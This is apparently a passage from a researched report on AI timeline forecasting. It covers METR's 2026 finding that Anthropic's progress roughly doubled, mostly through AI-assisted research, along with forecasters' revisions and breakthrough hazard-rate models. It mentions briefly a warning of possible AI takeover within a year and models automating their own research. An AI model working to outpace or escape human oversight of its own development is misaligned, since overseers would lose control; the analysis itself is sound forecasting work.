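| o3, April 2025 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 91 to 137 minutes | 192 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 137 to 289 minutes | 102 days |

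Greenblatt and Kokotajlo made their August revisions right after the slowest stretch of the year. Over the whole period from o1 to Claude Opus 4.5, the doubling time was about 119 days, roughly half what it had been between GPT-4 and o1. Each figure depends on two noisy measurements. The noisiest is the horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval from under 2 hours to over 20 hours.

Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) suggests why many people missed this. The year's largest gains were in coding agents, which most people never use. The chatbots they do use could already answer everyday questions well, and OpenAI found that the average ChatGPT user hardly cared about further improvements.

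### How capability rose while pretraining stalled

The companies have since published some of the data that forecasters lacked. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) reports the log-perplexity of the company's models, as disclosed by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. Log-perplexity measures how well a pretrained model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code, and lower is better. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4.

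Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, then compared OpenAI's numbers with scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the figures:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four but is only the third most capable. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4.5 gives the correct next token a typical probability of 41.6%, compared with 40.5% for GPT-4o.

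Log-perplexity misses most of what reinforcement learning adds. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that this metric covers only the pretrained model, before reinforcement learning teaches the model to solve science problems or write code. GPT-4 had picked up some ability to work through problems in steps from its training text. OpenAI then trained later models to use that ability by rewarding correct answers. The same method is also used to train agents on longer tasks, in which the model runs programs, reads the results and tries again.

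Training a model to reason could take much less computation than pretraining it. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to pretrain its V3 model and about 0.6 × 10²⁴ more, less than a fifth as much, to turn V3 into the reasoning model R1. The time horizon rose from 18 minutes for V3 to 27 for R1, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. A company that could get such a gain this way had good reason to postpone a much larger pretraining run, even if scaling up pretraining still worked.

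In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's data as showing that pretraining hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training and reasoning. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artifact of measurement, and OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of text. But Anthropic's data are similar. Three versions of Claude Sonnet released between June 2024 and February 2025 had nearly the same pretraining loss, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

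Pretraining progress has since picked up again, so the disappointing runs of 2024 were a temporary slowdown. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's log-perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI attributes this mostly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and to a lesser extent to help from AI.

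Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms, not only from more computation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. DeepSeek-V3, for example, used about a sixth of GPT-4's estimated training computation, but its March 2025 version scored 11 points higher than GPT-4 on the ECI. Kaplan said most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, from July 2025, is five times that amount. Judging the pace of AI by the size of its largest training runs would therefore have missed much of the progress.

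McCandlish still calls computing power an important foundation for AI research, and the figures for Claude cover only the training of released models, not the experiments that led to them. A shortage of chips could still slow progress in the way Whitfill and colleagues describe.

### Which revisions were reasonable?

Even without the bad news about pretraining, forecasters had good reason to doubt a median of 2027. In spring 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of just under an hour. If horizons kept doubling every seven months, the rate METR had just reported, they would reach one work-month in mid-2029, and only at 50% reliability. In May, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued that METR's study was evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. To expect AGI in 2027, a forecaster had to believe that the trend would soon become much steeper.

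Greenblatt's revision was reasonable. He had named a specific result that would support very early dates, and when it didn't arrive, he lowered the probability of those dates while barely changing his forecast for 2033. He had less reason to expect time horizons to double every 170 days, since the year's average was 135. At 170 days, GPT-5's horizon would have grown to about 5 hours by February 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, was 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the range as 5 to 66 hours, so Greenblatt's pace matches only the bottom of that range.

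According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt also expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic instead found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, though nobody outside the companies could have seen that in August 2025.

Lifland was right to correct errors in the model, regardless of what was happening in AI. It was also reasonable for him to treat the programmer trial as a warning about self-reported gains. But the trial was weak evidence of how much AI would help in 2027 or 2028, because it studied only 16 people using the tools of early 2025.

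The pretraining slowdown was the weakest reason for moving a forecast later. Kokotajlo relied on it only in part when he moved his median back a year, to 2028, in February 2025. By then, o1 had already shown that capability could jump without better pretraining. GPT-4.5's disappointing performance didn't justify a much later date, because a better model was already on sale.

Todd couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, which was sensible. On the ECI, that would have meant about 12 points a year, close to the roughly 13 that the best models gained in 2025. Todd now thinks he predicted too little progress, both because the faster trend held and because he gave too little weight to a further acceleration. Few of the forecasters who pushed their dates back in 2025 had allowed enough for a further acceleration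 either.

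## Why did forecasters move their dates earlier in 2026?

Forecasters moved their dates earlier in two steps. In the spring, coding agents improved faster than the AI Futures Project had expected, and it moved its median dates more than a year earlier. In November, after eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Several forecasters then concluded that AI could take over AI research in 2027. Outsiders can check much less of the evidence for the second step than for the first, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found informative.

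### Coding agents in the spring

At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an Automated Coder was late 2029. Three months later, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, he moved it to mid-2028. Lifland moved his by a similar amount, to mid-2030, and both moved their medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) about a year and a half earlier.

Kokotajlo and Lifland kept their model but changed its inputs. Time horizons grew faster on METR's revised tasks than on the old ones, and results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed on the faster trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, which raises the implied growth in horizons from about 4.5-fold a year to eightfold. Lifland cut his estimate to 4.5 months. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the 80% horizon he required for an Automated Coder from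 three work-years to one.

The shorter doubling time moved the forecast more than the other change did. In the earlier worked example, which starts from a 3.1-hour horizon in May 2026, the two changes together move the Automated Coder from May 2031 to June 2029 if the doubling time stays constant. The shorter doubling time accounts for about 16 of those 23 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, it accounts for about 10 of 13 months. So most of the revision came from an input that METR's data could support, and the rest came from Kokotajlo's impression of one model.

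AI companies' revenue also grew faster. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts the combined revenue growth of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualized eightfold in early 2026. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion in early February, nine months after its release.

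Combined revenue growth could speed up like this even if no company grew faster than before. Suppose one company has $10 billion in revenue and triples it every year, while another has $1 billion and grows tenfold every year. Their combined revenue grows 3.6-fold in the first year, 4.8-fold in the second and 6.7-fold in the third, because the faster-growing company becomes a larger part of the total. Todd describes much the same pattern, with OpenAI growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. It was unclear whether Anthropic could keep up its pace once it made up most of the total.

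The AI Futures Project also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept saying, in public and in private, that automated AI research would arrive sooner than the group expected. The group noted that many other researchers expected it later.

### Doubts that lasted into the summer

Other forecasters doubted that AI was already speeding up research much. In April, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that, taken literally, this meant Anthropic would be just as happy with no AI assistance if every technical employee did four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The post called this very unlikely, and its author said they would radically shorten their timelines if they believed it.

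Ryan Greenblatt's forecasts seem to have been close to Lifland's that spring. A commenter on a forum copy of the *q1 2026 timelines update*, probably Greenblatt (a reply mentions "your post GPT-5 update"), gave a somewhat earlier date than Lifland for an Automated Coder and a somewhat later one for TED-AI.

In June, Scott Alexander, who had helped write *AI 2027*, gave AGI a 25% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034. A reader of Astral Codex Ten quotes him as defining AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. If both dates mean the end of the year, the forecast implies a chance of about 17% a year through 2027 and then, if AGI hasn't arrived, less than 6% a year. That drop makes sense for someone who thinks current methods will either succeed soon or run into an obstacle that takes years to overcome.

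In the AI Futures Project's August revision, Lifland and colleagues described their timelines as slightly shorter and their evidence as noticeably better. At the time, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which could replace a company's whole human research staff, would arrive before 2029. Lifland's median was around 2030.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5, 2026. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's internal benchmark scores, training data, headcounts and staff surveys, and interviewed about fifteen of its employees. METR did not test the unreleased models itself and had not asked to.

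The central figure is METR's estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic therefore made roughly as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old rate. The scores come from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. For a model that Anthropic never released, METR used the date when most employees got access in place of a release date.

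The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models make a lasting increase in the pace of progress more plausible. The public models' scores alone could also fit a single jump in the spring, when Mythos appeared, with the old rate before and after it. That would put Anthropic some months ahead of schedule but give no reason to expect faster progress in 2027. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three internal models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, that finished training between July and October. According to Mowshowitz, adding the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in one of Anthropic's own model reports, to 1.9.

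METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, "perhaps" 80%. The 80% figure is a judgment, and Anthropic's researchers had no consensus on it. One thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more ideas.

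So far AI mostly assists with model training, and METR concluded that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts on its own, although researchers reported early signs that this might change soon. METR also saw no shortage of data, computing power or new algorithmic ideas that would stop progress over the next twelve months. It isn't confident on this point because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

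### How solid is the figure?

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers errors in the models' scores but not the choice of which models to include. When METR tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. Most of the METR team, but not all, thought the pace had roughly doubled, and said that 1.3 or 3, both outside the interval, would not surprise them.

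The result also depends on how fast Anthropic was improving before October 2025. Suppose scores used to rise by 10 points a year and now rise by 19. If the 10 reflects an unusually slow period and Anthropic's normal pace was 13, the new pace is only about 1.5 times normal. METR says a slow early period is one reason it might be overestimating the acceleration. When it included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

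OpenAI's November report is another reason for caution, because it found only a small rise in the company's rate of progress on a measure similar to Anthropic's. OpenAI's pretraining, measured by log-perplexity, has improved much faster since early 2026, so a company can speed up one part of its work without speeding up the whole by much. If AI assistance alone were enough to double the pace, OpenAI should have seen a similar speedup, since it is a close rival with strong models of its own. Anthropic may use AI better than OpenAI does, or some of Anthropic's acceleration may come from recovering after a slow period. The difference between the two companies matters less for the date of the first AGI than it might seem, because only one company has to build it.

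Both companies' measures favor tasks with clear instructions and easily checked answers. A large part of research is choosing which experiments to run, which is much harder to score. The measures could overstate or understate progress, since METR also notes that growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact.

### The redactions

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published version. METR could state its conclusions freely and say where they depended on redacted material. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including most of its basis for attributing the acceleration to AI. METR acknowledges that the public must therefore rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal.

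Sam McCandlish of Anthropic defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That is a real drawback of disclosure, but the redactions also prevent outside forecasters from examining the strongest evidence for AI's role.

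There are some reasons to trust METR anyway. It took no payment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models, and disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from the company. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also criticized Anthropic's public risk report from August, which, as Brinsa recounts, put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. METR had read the private version, whose central estimate was just below 2, and calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. It concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

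### Why doubling progress takes much more than doubling labor

Ajeya Cotra argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a doubling is a much bigger change than it may sound beside claims that AI makes programmers many times faster. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the unredacted report.

Effective compute grows through more training computation and better algorithms. If training computation keeps growing at its old rate, any speedup must come from algorithms. If each used to supply half of the growth, doubling the overall growth rate requires the contribution from algorithms to rise from half of the old rate to one and a half times that rate, a threefold increase. If algorithms used to supply two-thirds, they need a 2.5-fold increase. Cotra allows for uncertainty about METR's estimate and uses a range of 2 to 3.

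Better algorithms come from researchers' labor and from computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so that research output is proportional to the square root of labor times the square root of computing power. To make output grow 2 to 3 times as fast with the same computing power, labor must become 4 to 9 times as productive.

The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months of this, AI must be speeding up researchers roughly tenfold. She compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every calendar day, which is much more useful than giving each one nine new colleagues.

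Anthropic staff gave a similar number in informal polls on the company's messaging system in October, where they voted with emoji. On average, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these polls as very loose evidence. Programmers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, so the match with Cotra's estimate could be a coincidence.

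Cotra's second step also depends on how much labor matters. In Thomas Kwa's simplified forecasting model, labor has at most 35% of the combined weight of labor and computing power. At 35%, making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast would require a 7- to 23-fold increase in labor productivity, even before ideas get harder to find. At 25%, it would require a 16- to 81-fold increase, which is more than most of Anthropic's staff would probably claim. This suggests that either experiments limit research less than Kwa assumed or AI explains less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

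Cotra calls the assessment the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years. She says a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if AI's help keeps compounding, but she doesn't give a probability for that outcome.

### The November forecasts

The AI Futures Project published its new forecasts five days after METR's report. Lifland and colleagues first estimated how much of the speed-up came from AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. In the spring, the group had judged that events were moving about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*, but on this one measure they were now five months ahead of the scenario.

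All of the update's authors now expect an SAR in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, and they give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. METR's report was the largest single reason but not the only one. They also tried several quick methods:

| Method | Date for an SAR | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 | Progress stays at its new pace but gets no faster |
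| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 | More automation doesn't speed up progress further |
| Extend staff's own reports of how much AI helps | Mid-2028 | The reports are accurate and keep growing exponentially |
| Extend the growth in AI's help per point on the ECI | July or December 2027 | July if AI gave no real help a year ago, December if the staff reports are right |
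| Toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 | Better software alone can cause runaway progress |
| Rerun the group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR | February 2027 | The model is sound and only its inputs were wrong |

In the last method, the forecasters discard every simulation run in which AI isn't speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026, and use the dates in the remaining runs as the new forecast. With Kokotajlo's August inputs, fewer than 4% of runs would show a speed-up that large.

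So few runs match METR's number that the model may be missing something, and the runs that do match may do so for the wrong reasons. In the typical matching run, AI already has the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that AI mostly assists. Many of these runs also take off very suddenly. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later, because going from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower growth than in most of those runs. The group looked for why its model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

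The straight-line method is more persuasive because it doesn't assume further acceleration, but forecasters still have to judge how good AI's research taste is now and how much better it must get. The agreement among the methods is also weaker evidence than the number of methods in the table suggests, because most of them start from METR's estimate or Anthropic's own data.

Other forecasters also moved their dates earlier. Nextgov/FCW reported in November that the forecasting group Sentinel had changed its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data on automation and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Dwarkesh Patel, who in 2025 gave even odds that AI would learn on the job like a human by 2032, moved toward earlier dates. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher,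 warned of a possible AI takeover within a year.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Earlier median | Later median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AC | Late 2029 (December 2025) | Mid-2028 (spring 2026) |
| Lifland | AC | 2032 (December 2025) | Mid-2030 (spring 2026) |
| Kokotajlo | SAR | End of 2028 (August 2026) | 2027 (November 2026) |
| Lifland | SAR | About 2030 (August 2026) | 2027 (November 2026) |
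| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | 2031 | About 2028 (November 2026) |

Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of these changes but does not go as far as the AI Futures Project. He puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 under 50%, "but not so far under". Barring a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### Did they overreact to one report?

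Forecasters may have overreacted, because a small error in the estimated acceleration would remove most of the reason to revise. METR says it would not be surprised if the true acceleration were 1.3. If AI still accounts for 80% of that acceleration, it is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.24. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, so this result would have called for hardly any revision. Mowshowitz worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a serious possibility.

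Mowshowitz's main criticism is that the forecasters should have moved their dates months earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for some time that AI was speeding up their research. About six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic estimated a speed-up factor of at least 1.5 in the document it published with Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz had already moved his own dates, so METR's findings changed them only slightly. On this view, a forecaster who jumped from 2030 to 2027 in a week was mostly responding to evidence they had neglected.

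This is partly fair. The AI Futures Project had noted in the spring that company researchers expected automated research sooner than it did, and had chosen to give their views little weight. But companies benefit from seeming ahead, especially when they are preparing to sell shares, as Anthropic was. It was reasonable to wait for outsiders to check such claims, and Anthropic's public account in August had been more reassuring than its private one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

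How far a forecaster should have moved depends on what they believed before and how much they trust METR on evidence they can't see. Suppose someone in August thought there was a 20% chance that AI was already close to doubling the pace of progress. If METR would be four times more likely to publish these findings if this were true than if it were not, the chance rises to 50%. If METR would be only twice as likely, because the scores are ambiguous and the team disagreed, it rises to 33%. Someone who had already taken Anthropic's own estimates into account should move less, since METR's public figure comes largely from the same series of scores.

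By that standard, people who had been waiting for outside confirmation were justified in moving their dates much earlier. But an SAR in 2027 is the most likely outcome only if the speed-up is near METR's central estimate, the pace lasts, and AI research taste is already fairly close to that of the best humans. Each condition is plausible, but OpenAI's small rise and the estimate of 1.4 for all developers are evidence against the first, and there is little public evidence about the third. Mowshowitz's figure of somewhat under 50% fits the published evidence better than the AI Futures Project's forecast does.

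## How can a forecast allow for a breakthrough nobody foresees?

Forecasts that extend a trend assume that future progress will come from much the same kind of work as past progress. A new idea could bring AGI years earlier than the trend suggests. But if AGI needs an idea that nobody has had yet, AI could keep improving on every benchmark and still fall short. Forecasters can allow for such a breakthrough with a constant chance each year, an estimate based on past failure, or a yearly chance that rises and falls with computing power and research effort. With plausible inputs, allowing for a breakthrough from outside the trend raises a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2029 to between 27% and 37%, though the higher figure probably counts some breakthroughs twice.

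### A constant chance each year

The simplest method gives a breakthrough the same chance in every year until it happens. Forecasters call this yearly chance a hazard rate. If the rate is λ, the chance of a breakthrough within t years is:

P = 1 − e^(−λt)

Here e is about 2.718. At 3% a year, the chance is 8.6% within three years and 26% within ten. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, thinks theoretical breakthroughs follow this pattern. In *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers* (2025), Ruthenis calls their timing memoryless, meaning that a long wait doesn't make a breakthrough any more likely in the following year.

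Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2026 gives continued trends a 20% chance of producing AGI by the end of 2029, and thinks a breakthrough could independently produce it at a rate of 3% a year. The chance that both routes fail is 0.80 × 0.914, or 73%, which leaves a 27% chance of AGI. At a rate of 8% a year, a breakthrough alone has a 21% chance of producing AGI within the three years, and the total rises to 37%.

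People disagree widely about the rate. In a 2025 discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo suggested about 8% a year, while another participant preferred about 0.3%, which would barely change the total. Kokotajlo also expected that turning the new idea into superhuman coders would take developers another year or two. If AGI takes 18 months to follow a breakthrough, only breakthroughs in the first half of the three years count, and the total falls from 37% to 29%.

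One way to choose a rate is to multiply how often new ideas arrive by the chance that any one of them is enough for AGI. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which Benjamin Todd updated in October 2026, counts a new driver of progress every one or two years. More fundamental advances, such as the transformer (the design behind today's language models), arrive about once every ten years. A guess that one in three of these fundamental advances would be enough gives a rate of about 3% a year. A guess that one in eight of the smaller drivers would be enough gives about 8%.

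The formula also assumes that the forecaster knows the rate. If the rate is uncertain, a long period without a breakthrough is evidence that it is low. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 15%, for an average of 8%. After five years without a breakthrough, the lower rate would be about twice as likely as the higher one, and the average would fall below 6%.

### What 70 years without AGI suggest

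The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked what probability someone should give to the sun rising tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. His rule of succession adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, and uses the resulting share of successes as the probability of success next time.

Most accounts date AI research to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth. If each of the 70 years from 1957 through 2026 counts as a failed attempt at AGI, the chance of success in 2027 is 1/72. The chance of failing in all three years from 2027 through 2029 is 71/72 × 72/73 × 73/74, or 71/74. That leaves a 3/74 chance of AGI by the end of 2029, about 4%.

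Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, points out that the rule's starting probabilities are absurd. It gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. Counting each month of research as an attempt, rather than each year, raises the ten-year figure to 99%, though nothing about the research has changed.

Davidson keeps the structure of the rule but replaces the 50% first-year chance with an estimate based on similar projects. In 11 examples of major scientific and technological advances, for instance, the median time to completion was 75 years. Davidson favors a first-year chance between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as the central estimate. The result is a "semi-informative prior", a starting estimate that uses general knowledge about research but no evidence about how close AI is to AGI.

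If the first-year chance is 1/N and n years have passed without success, the chance in the next year is 1/(N + n). For the three years from 2027 to 2029, this gives:

| First-year chance | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 4.1% | 10% |
| 1/100 | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| 1/300 | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| 1/1000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Davidson considers 2000 as a start date because computing power comparable to the brain's had become affordable by around then. The later start more than doubles the figure from Laplace's rule but hardly changes Davidson's central one, because a few decades of failure are weak evidence to someone who already expected AGI to take centuries.

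The forecast changes more when attempts are counted by research effort instead of by year, with each 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far as one attempt. Davidson estimated that AI research was growing about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research overall, so each year contained about two and a half times as many attempts as in a typical field. This raised the central estimate for AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%. Counting 1% increases in the computation used for the largest training run instead gave 15%, partly because a late start date makes more sense for that version. Davidson's combined estimate was 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

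The computation used to train AI has since grown much faster than the more cautious of Davidson's two scenarios assumed. In that scenario, the largest training run of 2036 would cost $100 million, with computation 100 times cheaper than in 2020, which works out to about 6.5 × 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, so nearly all the growth that the scenario spread over 16 years happened in about five.

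A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a guide to Davidson's model, calls the model useless because a "first trial" of building AGI has no clear meaning, let alone a sensible probability. Davidson had already argued in 2021 that readers need not take the trials literally. They are a way to spread probability over how much time, research or computation AGI might take, and Davidson argues that the choice of inputs affects the answer far more than the choice of formula.

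A more serious limitation is that the model ignores what AI can already do. Davidson warned in 2021 that this made its near-term figures too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. The same omission probably makes the figures too low now that Anthropic is, by METR's estimate, improving its models about twice as fast as before. A forecaster also can't simply add Laplace's 4% to a trend forecast, because the 4% covers AGI by any route, including the trend.

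### A chance that follows computing power

If breakthroughs depend on computing power and researchers, the yearly chance of one should be highest while both are growing fast and should fall when growth slows.

Vladimir Nesov, who analyzes AI hardware on LessWrong, calculates in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) that the computing power of the largest training systems has been growing 3.55-fold a year. Cheaper computation accounts for about 1.4-fold growth, and bigger budgets for the rest. At that pace, a leading system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov doubts anyone would pay $770 billion unless AI had become far more capable by then. Once budgets stop rising, computing power would grow only 1.4-fold a year, and repeating the 2,000-fold increase expected between 2022 and 2028 would take another 22 years, until about 2050.

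80,000 Hours reaches a similar date by looking at the supply of chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the world's leading AI chips, which already take up about half of its most advanced capacity. After one more doubling, the supply can grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories. Those factories need machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, whose output may limit growth in chip production to 20% a year from 2029. With chips becoming 30% more efficient each year, computing power would grow by about 50% a year, down from a recent tripling each year. Growth in the research workforce would probably start to slow in the early 2030s too.

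The supply argument now looks stronger than the budget argument. AI companies' revenue has grown so fast that they might be able to afford a $770 billion system, but money can't quickly produce more factories and lithography machines. Todd allows that trillions of dollars in revenue might eventually overcome these limits.

Nesov's own forecast fits this argument, with about a 10% chance of AGI in 2026 and 2027 combined, about ten percentage points a year from then until 2032, and notably less per year afterward. Most of that probability comes from unknown breakthroughs and from abilities that might appear unexpectedly at larger scale. Todd very roughly gives a 40% chance to AI having transformative effects within the next few years, 30% to a slower path that gets there before 2036, and 30% to everything else, but says these numbers can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

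Suppose that every 1% increase in computing power has the same chance of bringing a breakthrough, as in Davidson's version. If growth in computing power slowed from 3.55-fold to 1.4-fold a year, there would be only about a quarter as many of these increases each year, and a breakthrough rate of 8% a year would fall to about 2.1%.

| Breakthrough rate from 2027 | Chance by end of 2029 | Chance by end of 2036 |
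|---|---|---|
| 8% throughout | 21% | 55% |
| 8% through 2029, then 2.1% | 21% | 32% |
| 8% through 2031, then 2.1% | 21% | 40% |
| 8% in 2027, then 16% because AI helps find ideas | 33% | 78% |

The third row allows for a delay. According to one reply to Nesov, companies take time to learn how to use much larger systems, so progress would slow noticeably only in 2031 or 2032. According to another, falling profit margins on chips and further growth in production would make the slowdown milder. New ideas also take time to produce results, so the real decline would probably be more gradual than in any of these rows.

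A slowdown after 2029 doesn't change the forecast for the end of 2029, but it should lower a forecaster's expectations for later years if AGI hasn't arrived by then. At a constant rate of 8% a year, the chance of a breakthrough in the next three years is 21%. If the rate has fallen to 2.1% a year, the chance is 6%.

### AI as a source of breakthroughs

AI that does research could keep the rate of progress from falling. 80,000 Hours describes a race between AI's growing ability to contribute to research and the limited supply of human researchers. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and the whole field can't keep growing that fast for long. If AI can make up for the shortage of researchers in time, progress could continue at the same pace or speed up.

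The table's last row assumes that AI doubles the breakthrough rate from 2028. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled is weak support for this, because AI could improve existing methods faster without finding new ones any sooner. Ruthenis gives about a 5% chance to an extreme case, in which language models automate their own improvement and become extraordinarily capable but still fall short of AGI. A shortage of chips would also limit research done by AI.

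The two routes to AGI are also less independent because AI can help with research. If the trend produces AI that is good at research, a breakthrough becomes more likely, so the routes will tend to succeed or fail together. In the earlier example, the routes had chances of 20% and 21%. Their combined chance would be 37% if they were independent, but only about 21% if they overlapped almost completely.

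### Is an essential idea missing?

The 20% for continued trends depends on whether current methods can reach AGI at all. Suppose a forecaster thinks that, if they can, there is a 40% chance that they will do so by the end of 2029. An even chance that current methods suffice then gives the 20% in the example. Other views give different totals:

| Chance that current methods suffice | AGI by trends alone | With breakthroughs at 3% a year | With breakthroughs at 8% a year |
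|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 32% | 38% | 47% |
| 50% | 20% | 27% | 37% |
| 20% | 8% | 16% | 28% |

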